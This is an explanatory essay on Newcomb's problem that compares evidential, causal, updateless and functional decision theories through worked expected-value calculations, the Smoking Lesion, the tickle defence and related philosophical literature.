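# Newcomb's problem as a test of updateless decision theory

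## Newcomb's problem and the two standard answers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. A predictor forecasts whether an agent will take one box or two, and fills one of the boxes according to that forecast before she chooses. Two rules that almost everybody accepts in other cases lead to opposite answers here. Philosophers have therefore used the problem for more than fifty years to compare theories of rational choice, chiefly causal and evidential decision theory. Defenders of a newer rival, updateless decision theory (UDT), also appeal to it. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looked best before any evidence came in.

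William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem. Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, published it in 1969 and returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). For the 1974 piece, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner gave Nozick his column in *Scientific American*, and Nozick restated the problem and reviewed the letters readers had sent in.

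This report's standard version of Newcomb's problem comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has since gone away, its forecasts are right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's reliability and asked only for "enormous confidence" in it. He also added a rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to let a random event decide.

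The predictor's 99% accuracy has to hold for each choice separately. Suppose 99 people in 100 one-box and a predictor forecasts one-boxing every time. It is right 99% of the time overall, but it is wrong about every two-boxer and its opaque box is always full, so anyone who wants money should take both boxes. The figure therefore means that the opaque box is full for 99% of one-boxers and empty for 99% of two-boxers.

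| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The argument for each choice

The argument for two-boxing compares the two acts within each column of the table. Either the million is in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, the agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case. When one act does better than another in every possible state of the world, it *dominates* the other, and the principle of dominance is to choose the dominating act. Nozick illustrated the argument with a version in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and someone has been staring into it for a week. He saw no significant difference between this version and the original, and the onlooker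 makes it hard to think of the contents as still undecided.

Many of the magazine's readers took the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that this reading makes the argument too easy to dismiss. The two-boxer fully expects to get $1,000 but still thinks that taking both boxes is the better choice.

The argument for one-boxing is that it has a far higher expected value, which is the average of an act's possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen the agent's choice, so she will almost certainly get $1 million if she takes only the opaque box and $1,000 if she takes both.

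Two-boxing no longer dominates if we redraw the table with the states "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong". Two-boxing then brings $1,000 if the predictor was right and $1,001,000 if it was wrong, while one-boxing brings $1,000,000 if it was right and $0 if it was wrong. Neither act is better in both states. So whether dominance applies depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and some divisions are plainly bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* blocks this reasoning by requiring the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts.

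Much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what "independent" means. On a probabilistic reading, a state is independent of the acts if it is equally likely whichever act the agent performs. "The opaque box is full" fails this test, since its probability is 99% given one-boxing and 1% given two-boxing. Dominance would therefore not apply, and the agent would choose by expected value. Nozick formulated this position in his original essay and then gave it up because of a case like the following.

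Nozick described a man who knows that his father is either S or T, but not which. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and the gene for it also makes people tend toward scholarly life. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic however long he lives. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the man should play baseball because choosing graduate school would make it likely that S was his father. His choice of career is evidence about who his father is, but doesn't affect it.

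Nozick concluded from cases like this that dominance fails only where the acts *influence* the states, so it holds in Newcomb's problem. He did not claim that the parallel settled the matter by itself, because whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers the parallel therefore has to explain why the hard case looks less clear. He asked the same of one-boxers, such as the reader who had declared the problem equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly.

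### The two theories and their formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) turn these two readings of independence into general rules:

- **EDT:** choose the act on whose performance the expected value is highest.
- **CDT:** choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value.

The rules usually recommend the same act, because acts that are good signs of a result usually help to bring it about. They can differ because one event can be evidence of another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no effect on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an act *auspicious* if it is a sign of good results and *efficacious* if it produces them. One-boxing is auspicious, but philosophers dispute whether it is the rational choice.

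Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a common form, which makes the difference easy to find:

EDT: V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) · Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) · Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

Here A is an act, K is one possible state of the things the act can't causally influence, C is one possible outcome for the things it can, and u is the value of the result, which can be measured in dollars. Pr(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent does A, which is the probability of K and A together divided by the probability of A. The formulas differ only in that EDT uses Pr(K | A) where CDT uses Pr(K).

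In Newcomb's problem K has two values, full and empty, because the predictor filled the box or left it empty before the agent chose. Once K and the act are in place there is only one possible payoff, so the inner sum reduces to a single cell of the table. For EDT this gives:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent one-boxes, because one-boxing has a much higher conditional expected utility than two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares note one exception, an agent who is already certain that she will two-box. She assigns one-boxing a probability of zero, so calculating its conditional expected utility would require dividing by zero.

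For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. It is the same p for both acts:

U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of p, so a CDT agent doesn't need to know how likely the million is. Her expected value calculation gives the same answer as the dominance argument.

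For an agent who is nearly sure that she will two-box, the CDT and EDT calculations differ only in the value of one-boxing. Because she expects to two-box, she thinks there is about a 1% chance that the opaque box is full, so two-boxing is worth about $11,000 under either theory. When she evaluates one-boxing, a CDT agent keeps the chance of a full box at 1% and gets about $10,000, while an EDT agent raises it to 99% and gets $990,000.

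William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to the magazine, thought that the one-boxer's calculation compares the average takings of people who one-box with those of people who two-box, when the agent needs to compare the payoffs open to one individual. Nozick agreed that this was where the difficulty lay, but the objection alone doesn't justify two-boxing. The individual still needs, for each of her acts, a probability that the box is full, and EDT and CDT disagree about which probability to use.

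The predictor can be far worse than 99% before EDT's recommendation changes. Let r be its accuracy. Then V(one-boxing) is r × $1,000,000, and V(two-boxing) is (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000. One-boxing has the higher value when

r × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, that is, when r > 0.5005.

An EDT agent thus one-boxes against any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold is so close to chance because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. Many of the readers in Gardner's column calculated the same figure and saw no further problem.

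The calculation assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. If it isn't, the cutoff changes. The political scientist William Riker suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers merely have different utility curves for money. Nozick replied that two people could make the same choices among all ordinary gambles and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem. His reply seems right, since the case for two-boxing needs only the premise that more money is better than less.

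Decision theorists have formulated CDT in several ways. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each payoff by the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do A, K would be the case". The agent's act does not cause the prediction, so the opaque box is as likely to be full if she were to one-box as if she were to two-box. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of the idea in 1978. Brian Skyrms and Lewis later dropped the conditionals and built the causal facts into the states K, as in the formula above. These versions can differ in unusual cases, but they all favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

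### How philosophers divide

The essay *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's early observation that nearly everyone finds the right choice obvious, but people split almost evenly over which choice it is. But of the first 148 letters sent to him at *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 were for one box and 37 for both. Another 13 writers thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended some form of cheating, and four held that such a predictor could not exist.

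Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed them in 2020. According to its *Survey Results*, 1,071 people answered the question, of whom 39.03% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned toward one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse both options.) Another 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Specialists in decision theory were much less divided, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one, but there were only 48 of them.

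Two-boxing is the majority view among those who have studied the problem most, but well under half of the profession as a whole favors it. The usual objection is that one-boxers end up richer.

### Epistemic states and policies

EDT and CDT are theories about single acts, which the agent evaluates using what she knows at the time, while UDT is a theory about policies. To compare the three theories, we need a few more terms, which we can introduce with an everyday case.

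A commuter reads the weather forecast before she leaves home. On 40 mornings in 100 the forecast is for rain, and rain falls on 30 of them. On the other 60 it is for a dry day, and rain falls on 3. She counts carrying an umbrella as a $1 loss and getting soaked without one as a $10 loss.

Her *epistemic state* is what she knows and observes when she chooses. The two that matter here are having read "rain" and having read "dry". A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every epistemic state she might be in, for example "carry the umbrella if the forecast is rain, and otherwise leave it at home".

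*Updated expected value* uses probabilities that take the observation into account. After a forecast of rain, the chance of rain is 75%, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected cost of $7.50, compared with $1 for carrying it. After a dry forecast, the chance is 5%, and the expected cost of leaving it falls to 50 cents. *Prior expected value* uses the probabilities she held before she read the forecast. With these probabilities, following the forecast has an expected cost of 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $0.50, or 70 cents a morning, compared with $1 for always carrying the umbrella and $3.30 for never carrying it.

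In the commuter's umbrella decision, the policy with the highest prior expected value consists of exactly the acts with the highest updated expected values. This is because what happens to her when the forecast is rain doesn't depend on what she would have done had it been dry, so she can work out the best policy one forecast at a time. A theory that ranks acts by updated expected value, as standard CDT and EDT do, is *updateful*. A UDT agent instead follows the policy with the highest prior expected value, whatever she has since observed. Both approaches recommend the same acts in the umbrella case.

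The difference between choosing a policy and choosing an act can matter when a predictor responds to what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. In the standard Newcomb problem, the two choices are equivalent, because the agent faces a closed box whatever the forecast was and so has only one epistemic state to plan for. If she could look into the opaque box first, she would have two states to plan for, seeing the million and seeing nothing, and what she finds could depend on what she would have done had she found the opposite.

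Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether the correlation between the agent's choice and the contents of the box gives her a reason to one-box, given that her choice does not cause the contents. This question already arises when the box is closed, and EDT and CDT agents disagree about it even though both are updateful. The second is whether an agent in one epistemic state has any reason to care what she would do in a different one. Answering yes to the first question does not commit her to answering yes to the second. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that an EDT agent who one-boxes when the box is closed will take both boxes once she is certain of what is inside, even if it is the million.

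## How updateless decision theory chooses

An EDT agent who one-boxes when the box is closed switches to two-boxing after looking inside, because she recalculates with what she has seen. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a way of choosing without this recalculation. The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory.

### Dai's proposal

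Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string, Y. In the terms used so far, X is the agent's epistemic state and Y is her act.

Dai then asks what would follow if S, on input X, returned Y rather than some other string Z. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine would receive Y instead of Z, and one can trace the effects from there. The choice also affects programs that never run S but run something logically tied to it, such as a subroutine written differently that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first bit of that output.

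Dai applies this to the physical world by treating the universe as a program that contains S. Newcomb's problem can be written this way in a few lines. The world program computes a forecast of what S returns on input X and fills the opaque box if the forecast is one-boxing. Later it runs S on X and pays out. If the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, the program runs S on X twice, once inside the predictor and once in front of the boxes, and S returns the same answer both times.

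The agent may not know which program she lives in, so Dai gives her a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over their combined execution histories. A program's execution history is everything that happens when it runs. If what she wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, her preferences reduce to a prior probability for each program and a utility for each history.

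When she receives X, she goes through the possible outputs and picks the one with the highest value of

W(Y) = Σ_E Pr(E | S(X) = Y) · u(E)

Here E is one combination of histories, u(E) is its utility, and Pr(E | S(X) = Y) is its probability, supposing that S returns Y when given X. A "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies these probabilities. Dai has no rule for calculating them, so the subroutine is a placeholder for a theory of how to reason under uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

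The formula uses X only as the input to which Y is the response. The agent does not rule out the programs in which she would never have observed X, and she does not raise the probability of the rest. Dai points out that she doesn't need to, because a program that never runs S on X and is logically independent of the result has the same history whatever Y is, so it cannot affect the comparison.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

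Dai soon noticed a fault in this first version. The LessWrong wiki's article *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the fault with an example in which someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and lets her choose between $10 and $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two choices differ.

An agent who optimises one output at a time has to guess what she would say in the other case. Suppose the coin shows heads, and let q be her probability that she would say "$10" on tails. If her answer on heads doesn't change q, then saying "$10" is worth 10q dollars and saying "$20" is worth 20(1 − q). She says "$10" whenever q is above two thirds. She may reason the same way on tails, and then she gets $10 when she could have had $20.

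In the second version, from 2010, the agent chooses the complete mapping from inputs to outputs. For the coin there are four such policies. Saying "$20" on both sides is worth $20, saying "$10" on both is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so she always gets the $20. The general formula is

W(π) = Σ_E Pr(E | π) · u(E)

where π is a policy. The agent finds the policy with the highest W and then performs the act that this policy assigns to her actual epistemic state. This second version is the one that people now usually mean by UDT.

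It is safer to read Pr(E | π) neutrally, as the probability of E supposing that the agent's policy is π, even though it looks like the conditional probability in the EDT formula. We still have to specify what else changes under that supposition.

### The two ingredients

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) distinguishes two ideas in UDT. The first is that the agent chooses a policy using its prior, without conditioning on its observations. The second is that the agent treats everything logically tied to its algorithm, including predictions of its behavior, as dependent on the algorithm's output. Either idea alone can change what the agent chooses.

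A threat shows the effect of choosing by the prior. In an example from the wiki article, Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Say that a theft costs her $50 and hunting him down costs another $100, and that Bob has a 5% chance of stealing from someone who carries out such threats and a 90% chance of stealing from anyone else. Under the prior, carrying out the threat has an expected cost of 0.05 × $150, or $7.50, and letting thefts go has an expected cost of 0.9 × $50, or $45. Once Bob has stolen, however, retaliating would cost her another $100 and gain her nothing, so an updateful agent lets the theft go, while a UDT agent retaliates. Alice's policy affects Bob simply because he knows what sort of person she is. Game theorists usually exclude plans like hers by requiring subgame perfection, which means that every threat must be worth carrying out when the time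 comes.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only thing that matters is how an agent treats the dependence between the two choices. Two identical deterministic agents must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent assigns a probability p to the other agent cooperating, and p stays the same whichever act she considers. Cooperating is then worth 2p to her and defecting 2p + 1, so she defects. An agent who regards both choices as the output of one algorithm compares only 2 with 1, so she cooperates. Neither agent observes anything before choosing, so it makes no difference whether they choose acts or policies.

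Newcomb's problem with an opaque box resembles the twin case, because the agent has only one epistemic state to plan for. She sees no evidence of the prediction before choosing, so her prior and updated probabilities for the box's contents are the same. If the prediction depends on her policy and is right 99% of the time, W gives the same figures as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If she gives the full box the same probability under both policies, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, as in CDT. Evaluating policies rather than acts changes neither calculation.

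The agent's prior goes back to before she had heard of the boxes, so she has many other epistemic states to plan for. But in histories where nobody offers her the boxes, how she would have answered the offer makes no difference, so those histories add the same amount to the expected utility of both policies.

Someone convinced that one-boxing is rational has a reason to prefer UDT to CDT, but the standard Newcomb problem gives her no reason to prefer UDT to EDT. An argument for being updateless has to come from a case in which the agent has at least two epistemic states.

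### Updateless versions of CDT and EDT

If the two ingredients are separate, it should be possible to add policy choice to CDT or EDT without changing the rest of the theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) does this with diagrams whose arrows represent causal influence. In its diagram of Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy has its own node. One path of arrows leads from that node to her act, because she does what her policy prescribes. Another leads to the prediction, because the predictor bases it on how she is disposed to choose.

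An ordinary CDT agent evaluates an act by setting the act node and cutting the arrow that leads into it. The act then carries no information about the prediction, so she two-boxes. An updateless CDT agent instead sets the policy node, which affects both her act and the prediction. Adopting the one-boxing policy makes the million likely, so she one-boxes. Her calculation needs no backward causation or special logical kind of dependence.

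| Theory | How the agent evaluates an option | Opaque box | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and her observations | One-boxes | Cooperates |
| CDT | Sets the act and conditions on her observations | Two-boxes | Defects |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the policy | One-boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the policy in a diagram of physical causes | One-boxes | Defects |
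| FDT | Sets the policy in a diagram that includes logical links | One-boxes | Cooperates |

In MacDermott and colleagues' derivation, the updateless CDT agent defects against her twin because her policy doesn't physically cause his, even though both come from the same source code.

She one-boxes only because the diagram has arrows from policy to prediction, and it is debatable whether they belong there. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends them as part of a "policy-based" CDT, on which an agent who chooses to one-box also chooses to have been the kind of agent who one-boxes. One objection is that an agent can choose her acts but not her policy. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of decision problems paired with acts, so anyone who can freely choose the act in each problem can choose the policy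 too.

That reply leaves a problem about time. The predictor based the prediction on something that already existed, such as the agent's character last week. A causal decision theorist can accept that the agent is now choosing a rule as well as an act, and still deny that her present choice affects what she was like then. He would draw a causal diagram with two nodes, an earlier disposition that causes the prediction and a later policy that the agent chooses by deliberating, with no arrow from the policy to the prediction. In that diagram, the contents of the box are the same whichever policy she chooses, so an updateless CDT agent two-boxes.

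Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where updateless CDT goes wrong in this way. A researcher has a copy of an artificial agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident, from studying the code, that the agent will pay. The updateless CDT agent pays because its causal model contains no link between what it does now and what the researcher predicts from the old code. An agent that treats the researcher's calculation as another run of its own algorithm refuses to pay, so the researcher never releases the virus. A full definition of updateless CDT must therefore specify which things the policy controls.

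Updateless EDT avoids this question, because a policy can be evidence about an earlier prediction without controlling it. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the agent only needs to know how policies correlate with results. But the agent also has to count correlations that don't come from a predictor. Barnett rejects the evidential approach for that reason, using the example of a lesion that both disposes people to smoke and gives them cancer. An evidential agent would refrain from smoking, even though her policy has no effect on the lesion.

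### How evidence enters the choice

The word "updateless" can suggest that a UDT agent ignores what she learns. William MacAskill (2019) raised an objection of this kind against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Abram Demski, who defends both FDT and UDT, had told him that the relevant expected utility was calculated from the prior. MacAskill answered with a choice between two sandwiches. In his example, his prior was that he prefers avocado to hummus, but he has since tasted both and found evidence that he prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by the prior, but he should obviously eat the hummus.

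Demski replied that the policy that does best by the prior is to take whichever sandwich one likes. MacAskill has two possible epistemic states, since the tasting may favour avocado or hummus, and a policy assigns a sandwich to each. Suppose the prior gives a 70% chance that he prefers avocado, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 and the other 6. The prior expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 for always eating avocado, 7.2 for always eating hummus, and 10 for eating whichever the tasting favours. A UDT agent adopts the last policy, so she eats hummus if the tasting favours it.

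The wiki article may encourage the misreading when it describes Dai's first version as EDT with the observations dropped. Dai's formula evaluates an output *as the response to X*. Even by the prior, hummus is a better response than avocado to a tasting that favoured hummus. If we dropped the observation entirely, avocado would be the better sandwich by the prior.

Dai's own example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Somebody draws the balls one by one without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. She scores the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that comes up. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so an agent who updates will say 4/9.

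A UDT agent reaches the same answer by considering every order in which the balls could come out. Let q be the probability she states after seeing a red ball first. In half of the orders the first ball is white and q has no effect. In the other half the second ball is red 4 times in 9, so q contributes

½ × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

to her prior expected score. This is highest when q = 4/9. The ½ is the prior probability of seeing red first. An agent who updates replaces it with 1, which doubles the expression but leaves its highest point where it was.

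Choosing by the prior gives the same answer as updating in the urn and sandwich cases, for the same reason as in the umbrella case. Demski acknowledged that the two methods don't always agree.

### Timeless, functional and cohesive decision theory

Dai put UDT together partly as a guess at Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", after tiring of waiting for Yudkowsky to publish the details of the theory he had mentioned on the forum. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) later set them out. It adds nodes to causal diagrams to represent the outputs of abstract computations, and it represents the agent's decision as one of these outputs. The prediction and the act both depend on that node, so a timeless agent one-boxes. She also cooperates with her twin. Timeless decision theory treats dependence as UDT does, but its agent still chooses an act in light of what she has observed,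 rather than choosing a policy by the prior.

FDT came later and combines the two. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent chooses the output of her decision function for the observation she has made, rather than a whole policy. MacDermott and colleagues warn against mistaking this for updating, since she doesn't condition on the observation when she evaluates the output. In this respect FDT is like Dai's first version. Demski says FDT was meant as an umbrella term for the whole family, and he considers UDT the more concrete theory.

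The remaining disagreement between UDT and FDT is about dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares represent it with diagrams modelled on causal ones. The wiki article quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse this and hopes to get the dependence by conditioning a probability distribution, as in EDT, but one that allows for uncertainty about logic. MacDermott and colleagues nevertheless group Dai's theory with FDT because the intended notions of dependence seem to them to be the same. They add that the theories are hard to compare while neither has a formal definition.

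The idea of choosing by policy is older than any of these theories. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to a 2004 paper in which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied it to a decision problem with infinitely many steps. Christopher Meacham published a similar theory, cohesive decision theory, in 2010. He thought it a regrettable feature of a theory if an agent who follows it acts differently from how she would have bound herself to act, given the chance. His agent chooses a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. Barnett gives its value as

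C(π) = Σ_i Cr(ICr_i) · Σ_o ICr_i(o : π) · U(o)

ICr_i is one possible set of initial credences, the degrees of belief an agent should have before she has any evidence, and Cr(ICr_i) is her credence in that set. The inner sum has the same form as the UDT formula, with o for an outcome and U for its utility. Meacham deliberately left the colon's meaning open, so that one can read "o : π" causally or evidentially. His theory thus has the agent choose policies by her initial credences, but does not specify how outcomes depend on the policy.

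### What a UDT agent needs

A UDT agent needs a prior and a probability for each history under each policy to use the formula. Dai builds the prior into the agent from the start, along with her preferences. Because the agent never replaces it, an odd prior can keep affecting her choices even after she has seen strong evidence against it.

The account of dependence is harder to supply, and Soares and Fallenstein call UDT underspecified without one. Drawing the right diagram requires recognising every process that runs the agent's algorithm, even a copy in an unfamiliar programming language. It also requires specifying how strongly to link the agent to an opponent who does what she does only 80% of the time.

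Another version of updateless decision theory uses mathematical proofs instead of a diagram. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that some policy leads to each one. She adopts the first policy for which she finds a proof. Against an infallible predictor, she finds no proof that either policy yields $1,001,000, but she can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so she one-boxes.

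This version has two serious limits. First, when the predictor is right only 99% of the time, neither policy provably leads to any particular payoff, so the search finds nothing. Second, if one can prove that an agent will *not* adopt some policy, one can also prove "if she adopts it, the best outcome follows", because in standard logic a false supposition implies anything. An agent who runs the search on herself avoids this second problem, but the method can still misjudge what would be best for a simpler agent whose choice is easy to prove.

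Demski answers the charge of vagueness by saying that UDT is well defined when a problem is given as a single-player game tree with its dependences already laid out. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected value at the root of the tree. Newcomb's problem can take this form, but whoever draws the tree has to decide whether to put the 99% probability on branches that follow from the agent's policy. A two-boxer will not agree to put it there, because although she accepts that most one-boxers find the million, she denies that the box in front of her would have had different contents if she had followed the other policy.

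## Whether a correlation with the box's contents is a reason to take one box

The two-boxer's denial rests on an argument with three premises:

1. By the time the agent chooses, the million is in the opaque box or it isn't.
2. Her choice has no effect on which of these is true.
3. A choice that merely indicates that the million is there is no better for indicating it.

If all three hold, the correlation between her choice and the contents gives her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. A more accurate predictor wouldn't give her a reason either, since it would only make one-boxing a more reliable sign of what the box contains.

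Everyone in the debate accepts that the predictor makes its prediction and sets the box's contents before the agent chooses. Evidential decision theorists reject the premise that a correlation with the contents is no reason to take one box. Defenders of FDT instead reject the premise that the agent's choice has no effect on the contents, at least if "effect" covers more than causation. They agree that no signal travels back from the choice to the box, but they think the prediction depends on the choice in another way. The best-known counterexample to acting on correlations is therefore a problem only for the evidential reply.

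### The Smoking Lesion

Brian Skyrms published the Smoking Lesion problem in 1980. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Smoking itself doesn't cause the cancer, and people without the lesion get it 1% of the time. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

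Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that everyone who smokes has the lesion and everyone who refrains lacks it. For an EDT agent,

V(refraining) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(smoking) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

These figures match those for one-boxing and two-boxing, so the EDT agent refrains from smoking. A CDT agent assigns cancer the same probability whether or not she smokes, finds smoking $1,000 better, and smokes. Most philosophers side with her, because giving up cigarettes in this case means losing a pleasure without changing whether one has the lesion. Nozick's man who chooses baseball in order to have had a healthy father makes the same mistake as the EDT agent.

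Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent has to treat the two problems alike, so one-boxing is irrational if refraining from smoking is. In both problems, something outside the agent's control has settled whether she gets the million before she decides whether to take a sure $1,000. David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT endorses "managing the news", which means choosing an act because it would be good to hear that one had done it.

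Lewis's complaint doesn't depend on the Smoking Lesion, which even some opponents of EDT doubt is well posed. Isaacs and Levinstein support the complaint with a different case. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). In each of two rounds a light flashes, and its colour matches the coin 90% of the time, green for heads and red for tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red, and he is now looking at a red light.

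If John doesn't pay, the red light means torture is 90% likely. If he does pay, he may be looking at a light that he rigged himself. He has then seen either two reds, which mean torture is 90% likely, or a green and a red, which mean it is 50% likely. He can't tell which, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent who cares enough about avoiding torture therefore pays the dollar, even though paying doesn't affect the coin and only makes the light less informative. CDT and FDT agents don't pay.

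This calculation depends on a disputed view of what John learns. On a rival view, he learns only that at least one of the two lights is red, in which case paying doesn't lower his probability of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge this. They also deny that Newcomb's problem itself shows that EDT is news management, since other theories recommend one-boxing for different reasons.

### The tickle defence

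Some evidential decision theorists reply that their agent would smoke after all. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces the reply to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. Suppose the lesion works by giving people a craving, and the agent notices that she has it. The craving is evidence that she has the lesion, but smoking is no further evidence, because among people with the craving, smokers are no more likely than abstainers to have the lesion. If 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, her chance of cancer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2%, whether she smokes or not. An EDT agent who knows this smokes and takes the extra $1,000.

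The craving is the "tickle" that gives the tickle defence its name. Eells argued that a rational agent always has something like it. He thought a hidden cause could make her choose an act only through her beliefs and desires, so once she knew what these were, the act would give her no further evidence about the cause. This assumes a good deal of self-knowledge, and the defence would not work if a lesion changed her desires without her noticing.

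A bigger difficulty for one-boxers is that the defence also applies to Newcomb's problem. Something about the agent led to both the prediction and her choice. If she can discover it by reflection, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box's contents, so an EDT agent takes both boxes. Eells and Jeffrey were content with this because they wanted EDT to agree with CDT.

Skyrms doubted that reflection would take her that far. In his model of deliberation, the agent becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher expected value. He also assumed that the correlation between her act and the contents fades as she becomes certain of either act. With the usual payoffs, the two acts have equal expected value when a full box is 0.1 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 is $1,000. An agent who starts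 out undecided can grow more confident that she will one-box until the correlation has shrunk to this size, and then remain almost sure of it.

Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop thinking at that point, because some of the correlation remains and she could still learn from it. In his model the correlation keeps shrinking for as long as she deliberates, whichever act she leans towards. Once it drops below 0.1 points, she rates two-boxing higher, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes. He limits the result to agents who expect to be fully effective in carrying out their choices.

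Huttegger's result depends on the assumption that self-knowledge removes the whole correlation. This assumption is more plausible for a lesion than for a predictor. The agent can notice a craving caused by the lesion before she decides, but a predictor that has worked out how her deliberation will end knows something she can't learn by introspection while she is still deliberating.

### What the predictor computes

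Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational agent one-boxes and smokes, because a predictor models the agent to work out what she will do and a lesion doesn't. They point out that even a CDT agent would gladly commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, but would see no point in committing not to smoke. This shows that predictors respond to dispositions and lesions don't. It doesn't show that one-boxing is rational for an agent who has made no such commitment, because a two-boxer can answer that committing early *causes* a favourable prediction and choosing after the forecast doesn't.

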